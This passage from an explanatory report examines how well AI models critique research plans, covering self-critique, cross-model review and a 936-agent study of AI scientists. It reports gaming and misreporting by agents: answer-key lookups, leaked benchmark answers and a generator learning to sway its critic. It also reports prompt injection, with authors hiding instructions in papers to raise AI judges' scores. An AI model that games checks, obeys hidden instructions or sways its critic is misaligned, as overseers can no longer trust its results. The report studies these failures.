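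Web search can help a critic find missing prior work. With search available, Opus 4.8 ran an average of 12.4 searches per review. The reviews cited no fabricated sources, but they may have missed the most relevant ones. For the sleep study, a critic might find an earlier trial of the same exercise with nurses. It would still have to judge whether testing the exercise on students is a useful extension or a repetition.

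A much larger experiment suggests that models can review unoriginal work without marking it down much. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint of November 2026 led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, describes 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories that shared a preprint server for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) summarises the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People chose the topics and budgets. The agents wrote 936 studies, with code and data, and reviewed one another's work.

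Two Gemini models compared 202 of these agent studies with 202 human preprints, with authorship hidden. They scored the human papers only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. The researchers also compared what 125 agent studies on continual learning (how a model can learn new tasks without losing old skills) and 166 conference papers on the same subject contributed. About 90% of the conference papers introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, but only 20% of the agent studies did.

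The two results differ sharply (0.39 points in one comparison, 90% against 20% in the other), but the comparisons used different papers. Conferences select for novelty, so their papers are probably more original than the average preprint. Even so, a score from a model that has read only the text looks like a poor test of a research plan's originality.

### What critics catch when they can run the code

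The 936-agent study also compared reading a paper with testing it. In the study's last week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as editors and referees. Referees that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though these versions disclosed the limitation. The agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

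An objection from these referees was therefore almost worthless as a sign that a paper was broken. The effect of an objection on the odds is

odds after the objection = odds before × (share of broken drafts that drew it / share of corrected drafts that drew it)

Critics raised the objection against 11 of the 16 broken drafts and 10 of the 16 corrected ones, so it was 1.1 times as likely when the draft was broken. With equal numbers of each, the objection raises the chance that a draft is broken from 50% to about 52%. Sixteen pairs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The journal also spent only $52.65 on 1,408 reviews, less than four cents each, so more expensive critics might do better.

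Disclosing the lack of a control group removes a paper's main fault, because readers are no longer misled, but it doesn't fix the design of a plan. The critic of a plan should therefore repeat the objection until the design changes.

When the journal's referees stopped work during an outage, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each:

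- a program that checked answers by looking them up in the answer key
- a prompt that supplied the functions the model was supposed to discover
- a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

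A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). So the referees had some sense of which problems mattered, but nobody could tell which major criticisms were decisive without running the scripts. Those that didn't overturn the conclusion weren't necessarily wrong, since a correct criticism may leave the conclusion standing.

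According to a preprint's own summary, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, agents relying on the text "overlooked errors in experimental code". *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about research on the internal workings of AI models. It presents an evaluation system that reads a paper and runs its code, and gives an example in which three failures can't be found from the paper's narrative.

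Both studies concern computational research. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, notes that the experiment with 936 agents included no laboratory work. The experiment also relied on the laboratories' own reports of how much people had intervened. A research plan has no results to recompute, but a critic can still run parts of it. For the sleep study, the critic could generate artificial data with a known effect, apply the planned analysis and count how often it detects the effect. The critic could also test the program that assigns students to groups.

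To tell whether a plan is feasible, a critic often needs facts that aren't in it. A critic can calculate that a college trial for poor sleepers needs 356 students, but someone has to find out how many poor sleepers the college has and how many would volunteer. Other practical problems appear only when the work begins. In one study run by AI agents, thousands of error messages from an overloaded service showed up in a graph as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A critic of the plan couldn't have predicted the overload, but it could have asked for failed requests to be counted separately.

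There is little direct evidence on how well critics judge whether a plan is feasible, and it isn't encouraging. In Goel and colleagues' training run, the critic gave plans better and better scores for cost and effort while another model's scores got worse.

### Fooling the reviewer

Reviewing tools can also be manipulated, as Ananya (2026) reported for *Science News* in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. *The Story is Not the Science* reports that some authors hid instructions in their papers to get higher scores from AI judges. This works when the model follows text in the paper as an instruction. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) therefore includes deliberate attacks among the ways to evaluate a reviewing model.

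A tool can also give an unreliable score without any hidden instruction. In the 936-agent study, researchers checked 21 text-only judges using word-scrambled text, and all of them failed. A judge should rate a coherent paper far above a jumble of the same words, and one that doesn't may be responding more to vocabulary than to the argument. This casts some doubt on other scores from text-only judges, including the high marks for rigour that the agents' papers received.

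Training can reward a plan generator for swaying its critic, just as career advancement can reward a human author for swaying a reviewer. If certain phrases raise the critic's score, the generator will learn to use them, much as the generator trained by Salimi and colleagues learned to submit a placeholder. Removing hidden text from a plan won't prevent this. Checking claims against evidence outside the plan is a better defence, because the wording of a claim about a questionnaire doesn't change what the validation study found.

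### Can anyone foresee which ideas will work?

Human experts also struggle to predict results from an idea alone. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas written by either experts or a language model. Reviewers rated the ideas before they were tried and again once there were results. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the ratings changed much more on average for the model's ideas.

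| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, the model's ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. A likely reason for the drop is that reviewers of an untested idea had to speculate about results, while reviewers of a finished project could see them and applied a stricter standard of rigour. Si and colleagues checked whether the researchers had changed the ideas while carrying them out, and found that this didn't explain the drop.

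Goel and colleagues' experts expected better outcomes from the trained model's plans in 73.4% of comparisons, but those expectations may be wrong. The experts judged the plans before execution, as Si's reviewers did when they overrated model-written ideas. The two cases differ in that both plans in each of Goel's pairs came from a model.

In mid-2025, language models without special training were also poor at predicting which of two research ideas would perform better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested models by giving them a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and two competing ideas. Off-the-shelf frontier models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned a model for the task, and it did better.

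How much a prediction is worth depends on its accuracy and on how much the ideas differ. If *p* is the chance of picking the better of two ideas, then

average gain over tossing a coin = (*p* − 1/2) × difference in results

Suppose the breathing exercise would improve students' sleep scores by one point and later lectures would improve them by four. Choosing with a critic that picks the better intervention 60% of the time would improve scores by an average of 0.3 points more than choosing by coin toss.

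Later work also found that training helps. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used results from public leaderboards to train models to predict which of two ideas had performed better. Small models trained this way matched or beat frontier models. The data covered only language-processing research, and the study did not test whether the forecasts help researchers choose ideas. Leaderboards may also be an easier test than new plans, because they mostly list ideas that worked well enough to publish.

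The most recent evidence suggests that records of past experiments matter a great deal. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested 13 models on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments, which had taken over 171,000 hours on H100 chips, or about 65 hours each. The models had to rank proposed changes by how well they would work. The study measured success by Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted order with the actual one:

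*r* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of plans. A perfect ranking gives an *r* of 1, and a random one gives 0 on average. If a critic ranks five plans but swaps first with second and fourth with fifth, the squared differences add up to 4, and *r* is 0.8.

Giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised this correlation by 0.27. Such knowledge could improve the rankings more than switching models or increasing the amount of reasoning. When the models chose a fixed number of experiments to run over several rounds, knowledge from the same setting increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings increased it by 11.6%.

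A critic of machine learning plans could therefore learn to make useful predictions if someone records failed experiments as well as successful ones. This would be harder for the sleep study, because each trial takes a term, few colleges have run anything similar, and many failed trials were probably never published.

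## Can a model criticise its own work?

A language model can find faults in its own work, and does so best when it has exact rules to check against. Without such rules, it often overlooks its own mistakes and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles, mathematics, code and science questions, where researchers know the answers and can count the errors a revision fixes and introduces.

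### Four causes of failure

Suppose the user asks a model to review the sleep plan it drafted. The review may fail because the model lacks a fact that rereading the plan won't supply, such as the existence of an earlier trial of the same exercise.

The model may also stick to positions already taken in the conversation. If it argued earlier that a small college can do without a control group, its review may simply continue that argument.

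A model's preference for its own text is a separate problem. The model might be too generous to a plan written in its own style, even in a new conversation and with no author's name on the plan.

Conversely, a badly worded request can lead a model to invent mistakes. "Find the mistakes in this plan" implies that there are some, so the model may replace a good questionnaire.

| Cause | What it predicts | Remedy |
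|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model misses the fault whoever seems to have written the plan, and however often it looks | A literature search, test results, a rubric or a better-informed critic |
| Commitment to the conversation | The model catches the fault when someone else seems to have written the plan | Presenting the plan as someone else's, or reviewing it in a fresh session |
| Preference for its own text | The model favours its own plan even in a fresh session | A different model as critic |
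| A prompt that presumes an error | The model reports faults in sound plans and spoils them | A neutral prompt |

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) gives an example of a neutral prompt, which instructs the critic not to assume that the answer is right or wrong. The critic may report an error only if it can identify a specific one, and otherwise replies that it found none.

### Early successes and their critics

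Madaan, Tandon and colleagues made self-critique popular with *Self-Refine* (2023), in which one model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it. They reported better results on tasks such as dialogue and code, but almost no improvement in mathematics.

In the same year, Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to review their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. According to the summary in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and Llama 2 then did worse on school mathematics and common-sense questions. Performance tended to drop less in stronger models. The wording of the prompt also affected the results, and the prompt from Huang's team asked the model to find problems with its previous answer.

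Some earlier successes relied on the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. A loop that stops as soon as an answer is right cannot spoil a right answer, so its break rate is zero by design. A research plan has no answer key to protect its sound parts in this way.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed this literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and identified a second reason for overstated results. Some studies began with a poor prompt, then explained the task better in the request for feedback. The revised answers improved because of that explanation, and a better first prompt might have produced the same improvement.

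*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gives evidence that models prefer their own text. GPT-4 tended to score its own summaries higher than others that people considered about equally good. Models trained to recognise their own writing better also favoured it more. These scores were for short summaries, though, and a model that scores its own research plan too highly might still notice that the plan has no control group.

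Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested self-critique on formal planning problems, where a program can check every answer. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write and check plans for Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own plans than when a reliable external program checked them, largely because it approved many plans that didn't work.

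In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati separately tested whether models could judge if an answer was right, write a critique, and make use of one. The models did poorly at all three on hard problems, and having a model critique and revise its own answers often gave worse results than a single guess. Self-critique did help in ordinary Blocksworld, where it raised accuracy from 40% to 55%, but accuracy reached 87% with an external checker. The checker also made critiques largely unnecessary, because a model could make many guesses and let the checker pick one that worked.

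Kambhampati points out in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that many claims of successful self-checking came from tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, where a reliable checker is hardly possible. A worthless critique is much harder to expose in such tasks, which include criticising research plans.

### The same error under another name

A model that misses its own mistake may not know the right answer, or may know it but not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3". Tsui used trivial questions like this one, school mathematics with planted errors, and harder problems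 with errors that models had actually made.

Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28.4% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 64.5%. The average blind spot over 14 open models without extended reasoning was also 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

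A model that misses an error in its own output corrects the same error when the user makes it, so missing knowledge can't explain this blind spot. Tsui traces it to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example has no correction words such as "wait" or "however", so models rarely learn to stop and correct themselves. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76.0%.

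The 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how many real mistakes the remedy would catch. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Missing knowledge could therefore be a much bigger problem than commitment to the conversation for errors that arise naturally.

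Tsui's models were also continuing a reply without being asked to check it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In the other conditions, the model also saw a second copy of the claim, labelled as a user message, tool output or a stored memory. They counted how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, using 30 problems for each combination of model and subject.

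Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false arithmetic in its own reasoning, but rejected it in 86.7% of cases when a copy of it appeared as a memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3%. Part of this effect may come from the copy itself, which shows the model which claim to examine. Chen and colleagues tested this by putting the copy in brackets or tags without naming a source, and found that setting the copy apart and labelling its source each contributed.

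Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, who found that models could fix an error when told where it was but couldn't find it themselves. In a real review, nobody can tell the model in advance where the error is.

Relabelling also made the models point out more errors without making their final answers more accurate. Before, they had often worked out the right value without mentioning the error. This does little harm in arithmetic, where only the result counts, but a critic of research plans is useful only if it reports the errors it notices.

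Models may also have information about their errors that doesn't appear in their reviews. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes a classifier trained to detect wrong answers from a model's internal activity. For one model and one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, while the model's own assessment scored 0.74. The paper also cites evidence that a model becomes more confident in an answer after seeing that it gave the answer earlier, as commitment to the conversation would predict.

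### Models with extended reasoning

The blind spot seems to be reduced or absent in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, according to Chen and colleagues' account of Tsui's findings. The training data for these models contains many corrections. The typical example has 30 correction words in one collection that Tsui examined and 170 in another.

Chen's own results mostly agree. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B rejected 76.7% of the false claims in its own reasoning, and no label improved that rate significantly. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-30B rejected 53.3%. Labelling the claim as a memory raised this by 30 percentage points, while the other labels made almost no difference.

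Correcting a chain of thought while writing it is different from reviewing a finished answer. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked two reasoning models to criticise their own solutions to competition mathematics problems and try again. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, never produced an informative critique, and the 32-billion-parameter model produced one in 8.5% of cases. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 57.1% to 58.7% for the smaller model and from 72.1% to 72.9% for the larger one.

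Training the small model on 1,730 examples, many of them showing a critique and a revision, raised its average over five benchmarks from 51.1% to 61.9%. Much of the gain came from a set of four-choice science questions. The original model had scored 20.7% on these, worse than guessing, so the training may partly have taught it to give its answer in the right form. Without that benchmark, the average still rose from 58.7% to 66.3%, compared with 61.4% after ordinary training on the same questions.

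A model may fail to correct an error even when told that its reasoning contains one. In *FoE* (2026), researchers told Qwen3-8B that its reasoning contained an error. The model often corrected errors in its first solution to a problem, but when the error was in a later solution, it more often made no change or made a fake correction.

Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper. A strong model avoids the easy mistakes, so the ones left are those it is least able to detect. The experiments on blind spots and reasoning used only models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

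### Success in formal planning

The best evidence for self-critique comes from the kind of problem on which Kambhampati's group had found it inadequate. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a Blocksworld plan, check it, and try again if the check failed, up to ten times. Each new attempt could use the earlier plans and critiques. An external program assessed the final results but gave the model no help. For comparison, the researchers also ran the loop with that program, instead of the model, checking each plan.

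The scores below are percentages of problems solved. Logistics involves delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid involves finding a way through locked rooms. "Mystery" Blocksworld has the same rules as the original but misleading names for the actions.

| Problems | No critique | Self-critique | External checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
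| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved too, from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller Blocksworld problems, and GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2%. These gains are too large to be noise, and they show that self-critique can work without outside help.

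Much of the success comes from the prompt, which contains the rules of the puzzle and instructions for checking every step. The critic has to look up the step's preconditions, check that they hold, and write down the new position of the blocks. In one run, the plan's ninth step was to pick up block b2. The rules allow the hand to pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The critic had recorded that b3 was on top of b2, so it rejected the plan.

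Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of this prompt one after another, using 1,000 problems with 3 to 7 blocks.

| Critic's prompt | Before critique | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and three-step check | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| Three-step check, without the rules | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| Only "verify each action" | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| Only "verify the plan", reasoning aloud | 56.1 | 57.5 |

With the vaguest prompt, the gain almost disappeared. The loop ends when the critic approves a plan, and it ended after an average of about 1.7 rounds instead of 3.1, apparently because a general request to verify the plan made the critic approve plans too readily. Leaving out the rules reduced the gain less, perhaps because Gemini had already learned how Blocksworld works.

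The critic became stricter when the model wrote five separate critiques of each plan and the majority decided whether the plan passed. Voting raised accuracy on the smaller Blocksworld problems from 85.5% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% achieved with the external checker. If each critique has a 30% chance of approving a bad plan, and the critiques err independently, a majority of five will approve it about 16% of the time.

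The critic's most common error was approving bad plans, and it rarely rejected good ones. In another test, requiring two critiques to agree therefore worked about as well (84.5%) as taking five votes (84.6%). A stricter critic still approves good plans in this setting, but it may not do so with research plans, where false alarms are common.

### Many attempts, many critiques

Self-critique can also look more useful than it is when it uses a lot of extra computing. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), small models made eight attempts at each mathematics problem. Each attempt then went through four rounds in which the model continued, criticised and corrected its reasoning, and the most common final answer was selected.

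Bilal and colleagues tested a method that includes a written critique on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Accuracy with Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to 58.0%, compared with 29.6% for the best alternative, in which a separate scoring model picked one of eight attempts. When they removed the critique and kept the rest of the method, accuracy was still 55.6%. The critique therefore accounts for about 2.4 of the 28.4 points gained over the best alternative, or 12 problems.

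The comparison also gave both methods eight attempts, but a refined attempt takes 13 calls to the model (one to write it and three in each of four rounds), while an ordinary attempt takes one. A fairer test would allow the alternatives about a hundred attempts per problem. Refinement also did not always win. On olympiad problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.5% with refinement and 24.0% with the scoring model.

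Voting would be hard to use for research plans because it depends on answers that can match. Eight attempts at a mathematics problem may give the answer 12 five times, but eight plans for a sleep study will all differ, and the most common type of design may include a mistake that is just as common.

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-Coder* that even many critiques may not help. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to judge whether programs were correct. For each test problem, the model wrote ten programs and 64 critiques of each. Choosing the program with the most favourable critiques did not improve the results.

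Each critique was based only on the problem and the finished program, so commitment to an earlier conversation can't explain the failure. More likely, the critiques shared the same errors, which voting can't remove. Judging a program by reading it also requires predicting how it will behave on unseen tests, whereas in Blocksworld the critic only has to look up a short list of conditions.

Learning to judge programs made the model better at writing them. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, it solved 59.0% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 56.6% after training only on writing programs and 54.2% before either kind of training. So training a model to criticise may improve the work it produces, even if its critiques of finished work are of little use.

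### Rewarding the right change of mind

A model also has to decide whether to accept criticism, and a request that suggests an error can lead it to abandon a correct answer. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models science questions and then challenged, queried or endorsed their answers. The comments came from templates and contained no scientific information, so the model had to decide for itself whether its answer was right.

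On biology questions, the large model Qwen3-max went from 51.16% correct to 48.84% after revising its answers. It corrected 9.5% of its wrong answers and made 13.6% of its right ones wrong. These percentages imply only 8 answers corrected and 12 made wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. They still show how gains and losses can cancel out.

ReCrit's remedy is to reward the change between the two answers.

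| First answer | Answer after the comment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

A model rewarded only for its final answer gets the same reward whether it corrected a mistake or was right from the start. Training with this reward barely changed the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy after a comment (45.40% before training and 45.03% after). With the full method, its accuracy rose to 55.59%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 38.15% to 51.49%. About a quarter of the larger model's gain came from a separate model that read the answers and chose the final one.

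The trained models still spoiled good answers, and the smaller one did so more often than before training. Averaged over three subjects, the share of all questions it changed from wrong to right rose from 0.3% to 19.1%, but the share it changed from right to wrong also rose, from 1.4% to 5.5%. After training, it therefore fixed about 31% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 15% of its right ones. These rates produce a net gain for a model that gets most questions wrong at first, but they would lower the share of sound items in a research plan from 90% to about 80%.

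### Why research plans are harder to check

In Blocksworld, a plan is correct if every step is possible and the blocks end up in the right places. A research plan can meet the equivalent conditions and still be worthless. Every step of the original sleep plan is possible, but the plan has no control group. To see why this matters, the critic has to think of other explanations for an improvement, and no list of preconditions contains them all.

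Blocksworld is also a closed world. A block stays where it is until the hand moves it, so the critic can work out where every block is after each step. In a sleep study, students drop out, sit exams and tell their friends on the waiting list about the exercise. The critic can't calculate the state of the trial in week three, or tell from the text whether a plan that ignores these problems will run into them.

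Self-critique also seems to help less when a problem is written in ordinary English. Bohnet and colleagues tested models on Blocksworld in a formal planning language and in English, with prompts from Kambhampati's group. With step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised accuracy from 39.2% to 65.0% in the formal language, but only from 20.3% to 29.7% in English. Research plans are written in ordinary language, where a phrase such as "students who sleep badly" can conceal that nobody has decided who counts.

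Some parts of a research plan resemble a formal plan. An analysis of changes in sleep scores requires a score from before the exercise, recruitment requires ethical approval, and the trial has to fit into the term. A research group could write down these conditions and have the model check them one at a time, as Gemini did with the blocks. The model would then be less likely to approve a plan after a quick reading, but it would probably still miss a fault that the list didn't cover.

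## Is a different model a better critic?

A different model is often a better critic when it is also stronger. It is much less clear whether being different helps in itself, because most experiments that use a different critic also change the critic's ability. Most of the evidence comes from code, documents and problems with known answers.

### What changes along with the model

Suppose a model reviews its sleep plan in the conversation where it wrote the plan, and finds nothing wrong. A model from another developer then reads the plan and notices the missing control group. At least four things have changed:

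- The new critic has different *weights*, and so different knowledge and habits.
- It hasn't seen the *conversation* in which the first model wrote the plan.
- It may have different *instructions* and information, such as the research goal or a search tool.
- It may have more *ability*, in which case it would have found the fault in anyone's plan.

Instructions alone can make a large difference. When Song used fresh-session reviews to check a draft of *Cross-Context Review*, one session found 15 errors, mainly in the numbers and sections. A later session focused on the references and found that 7 of the 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names. If another company's model had done the later review, readers could easily have credited the model instead of the instructions.

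### Song's 900 reviews

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song tested ten kinds of review on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, running each kind three times per piece, or 900 sessions in all. Each piece contained five planted errors (150 in total): a false fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in its real setting, a passage readers could misunderstand, and an omission.

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for reviews in a new session. Some reviewers received only the work, and others also received the request that produced it.

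| Reviewer | Work only | Work and request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 | 24.0 |

Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original conversation.

GPT-5.4's best score (32.3%) is not significantly higher than Claude's in a fresh session (28.6%). A test on 30 pieces of work can easily miss a difference of a few points, so the two may not be equally good. The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-5.4 had the request and Claude didn't. Without the request, GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, which is not significantly higher either. When both models have the request, the gap is 8.5 points, but Song did not test whether it is significant. Even with the same prompt, the two models ran in different software, which adds its own instructions.

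The choice of outside model seems to matter at least as much as the choice between an outside model and Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model designed for low cost, scored 24.0% with the request. That is lower than Claude's score in its original conversation and 8.3 points lower than GPT-5.4's. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 is also uncertain. Before correction for multiple comparisons, its p-value is 0.020 if we leave out failed sessions and 0.071 if we score them as zero.

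The reviewers also have different strengths, which F1 combines into a single score. With the request, GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors (38.4%, compared with 20.0% for Flash), but Flash had higher precision (35.1%, compared with 28.6%).

### Two reviews from one model or from two

A team that can run two reviews could use the same critic twice or two different critics. In the first round of Song's experiment, where the critics were given only the work, Claude matched 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together matched 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 22 points.

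This gain could come from using a different reviewer or a better one. Comparing the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 helps to separate these explanations. On the 29 pieces where no session failed, the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors (52.4%) and the mixed pair matched 82 (56.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. So replacing both Claude reviews with GPT-5.4 reviews brings about ten of the fourteen points without mixing models.

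The 56.7% figure is also the highest for any combination of rounds. Mixed pairs matched 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews matched 30.0% to 42.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer in the first round caught only two more errors.

Song repeated the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public collection of right and wrong answers by older models. Reviews by a mixed pair of models found only 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the model that wrote them, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Mixing found more of the errors in GPT-4's answers and fewer of those in Llama 2's. False alarms also rose for GPT-4 and fell for Llama 2, so the second model may have been stricter in the first case and more lenient in the other.

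### Code, documents and gaps in the critic's knowledge

The average scores conceal a reversal between code and documents. These are F1 scores in percent, with ten pieces of work in each row.

| Work | Claude, work only | GPT-5.4, work only | GPT-5.4, with request | Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7 | 29.8 | 37.2 | 23.4 |
| Documents | 24.5 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 38.1 |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7 | 25.8 | 15.4 | 25.6 |

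On documents, every outside reviewer scored at least 30.1%, with or without the request, and Claude never scored above 24.5%. Even Flash, the weakest outside reviewer overall, beat Claude here. This is the experiment's best evidence that using a different model can matter apart from that model's ability. Song suggests that Claude's programming knowledge helps it review its own code, while other models bring different expectations to a document. Both explanations are guesses, and the scores have no margins of error.

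A research plan is more like a technical tutorial than a program, so a different model may be a better critic of it. But a tutorial contains many facts a reader can look up, while the critic of a plan mostly has to judge a design.

Outside critics also raise false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the critics' 1,995 false alarms (9.4%) to this cause. In 136 of these, the critic claimed that a feature or tool in the work didn't exist. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and didn't check the results by hand. A critic with old training data could make the same mistake about a research plan that uses a recent dataset. A web search would usually settle whether the dataset exists.

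The outside critics' severity labels were a poor guide to which comments were right. These critics rated 70.0% of their true findings major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. Claude's figures were 54.5% and 28.2%. For the outside critics, a serious label was 1.3 times as likely on a true finding as on a false alarm, compared with 1.9 times for Claude.

### Limits and a revised claim

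Song is the paper's only author, and the work hasn't been through formal peer review. All 30 pieces are in Korean, and most concern software. Nobody has audited the matching program by hand, and it can credit a comment that points to the right line but describes the wrong problem. It may also have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because it looks for Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first round were in English. GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of GPT-5.4's comments mention the answer files, but it could still have had access to them.

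Claude also planted the errors itself and recorded the correct versions. The experiment therefore can't show what may be an outside critic's main advantage, having information the generator lacks. If Claude mistakenly treated a questionnaire as validated on students, a critic with better information could correct the mistake, but Song's matching program would count the correction as a false alarm.

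Another weakness is that the session that ran the experiment copied Claude's reviews into files without keeping the raw output. In one of the three rounds of same-conversation review, 92% of the comments appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded this round and can't verify the others.

This audit also narrowed the conclusions of *Cross-Context Review*. In the first version, Song reported that a fresh session beat a single review in the original conversation, and that the conditions ranked the same way in all three rounds. However, the fresh session led in the first round (37.2% to 25.7%) and trailed in the second (25.0% to 28.6%). Without the excluded round, the averages are 28.6% and 27.1%, and the difference is not significant (*p* = 0.26). Including that round would have made it significant (*p* = 0.043). The paper still supports the claim that a review in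 a fresh session beats a second review in the original conversation.

### When Claude and Codex review each other

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each of two models reviewed both its own programs and the other's. This makes it easier to separate the effect of using a different model as reviewer from the effect of using a more capable one. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, wrote solutions to 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty, all published after the models' training data ended. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. It had to submit a final program, which could be the unchanged draft.

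| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
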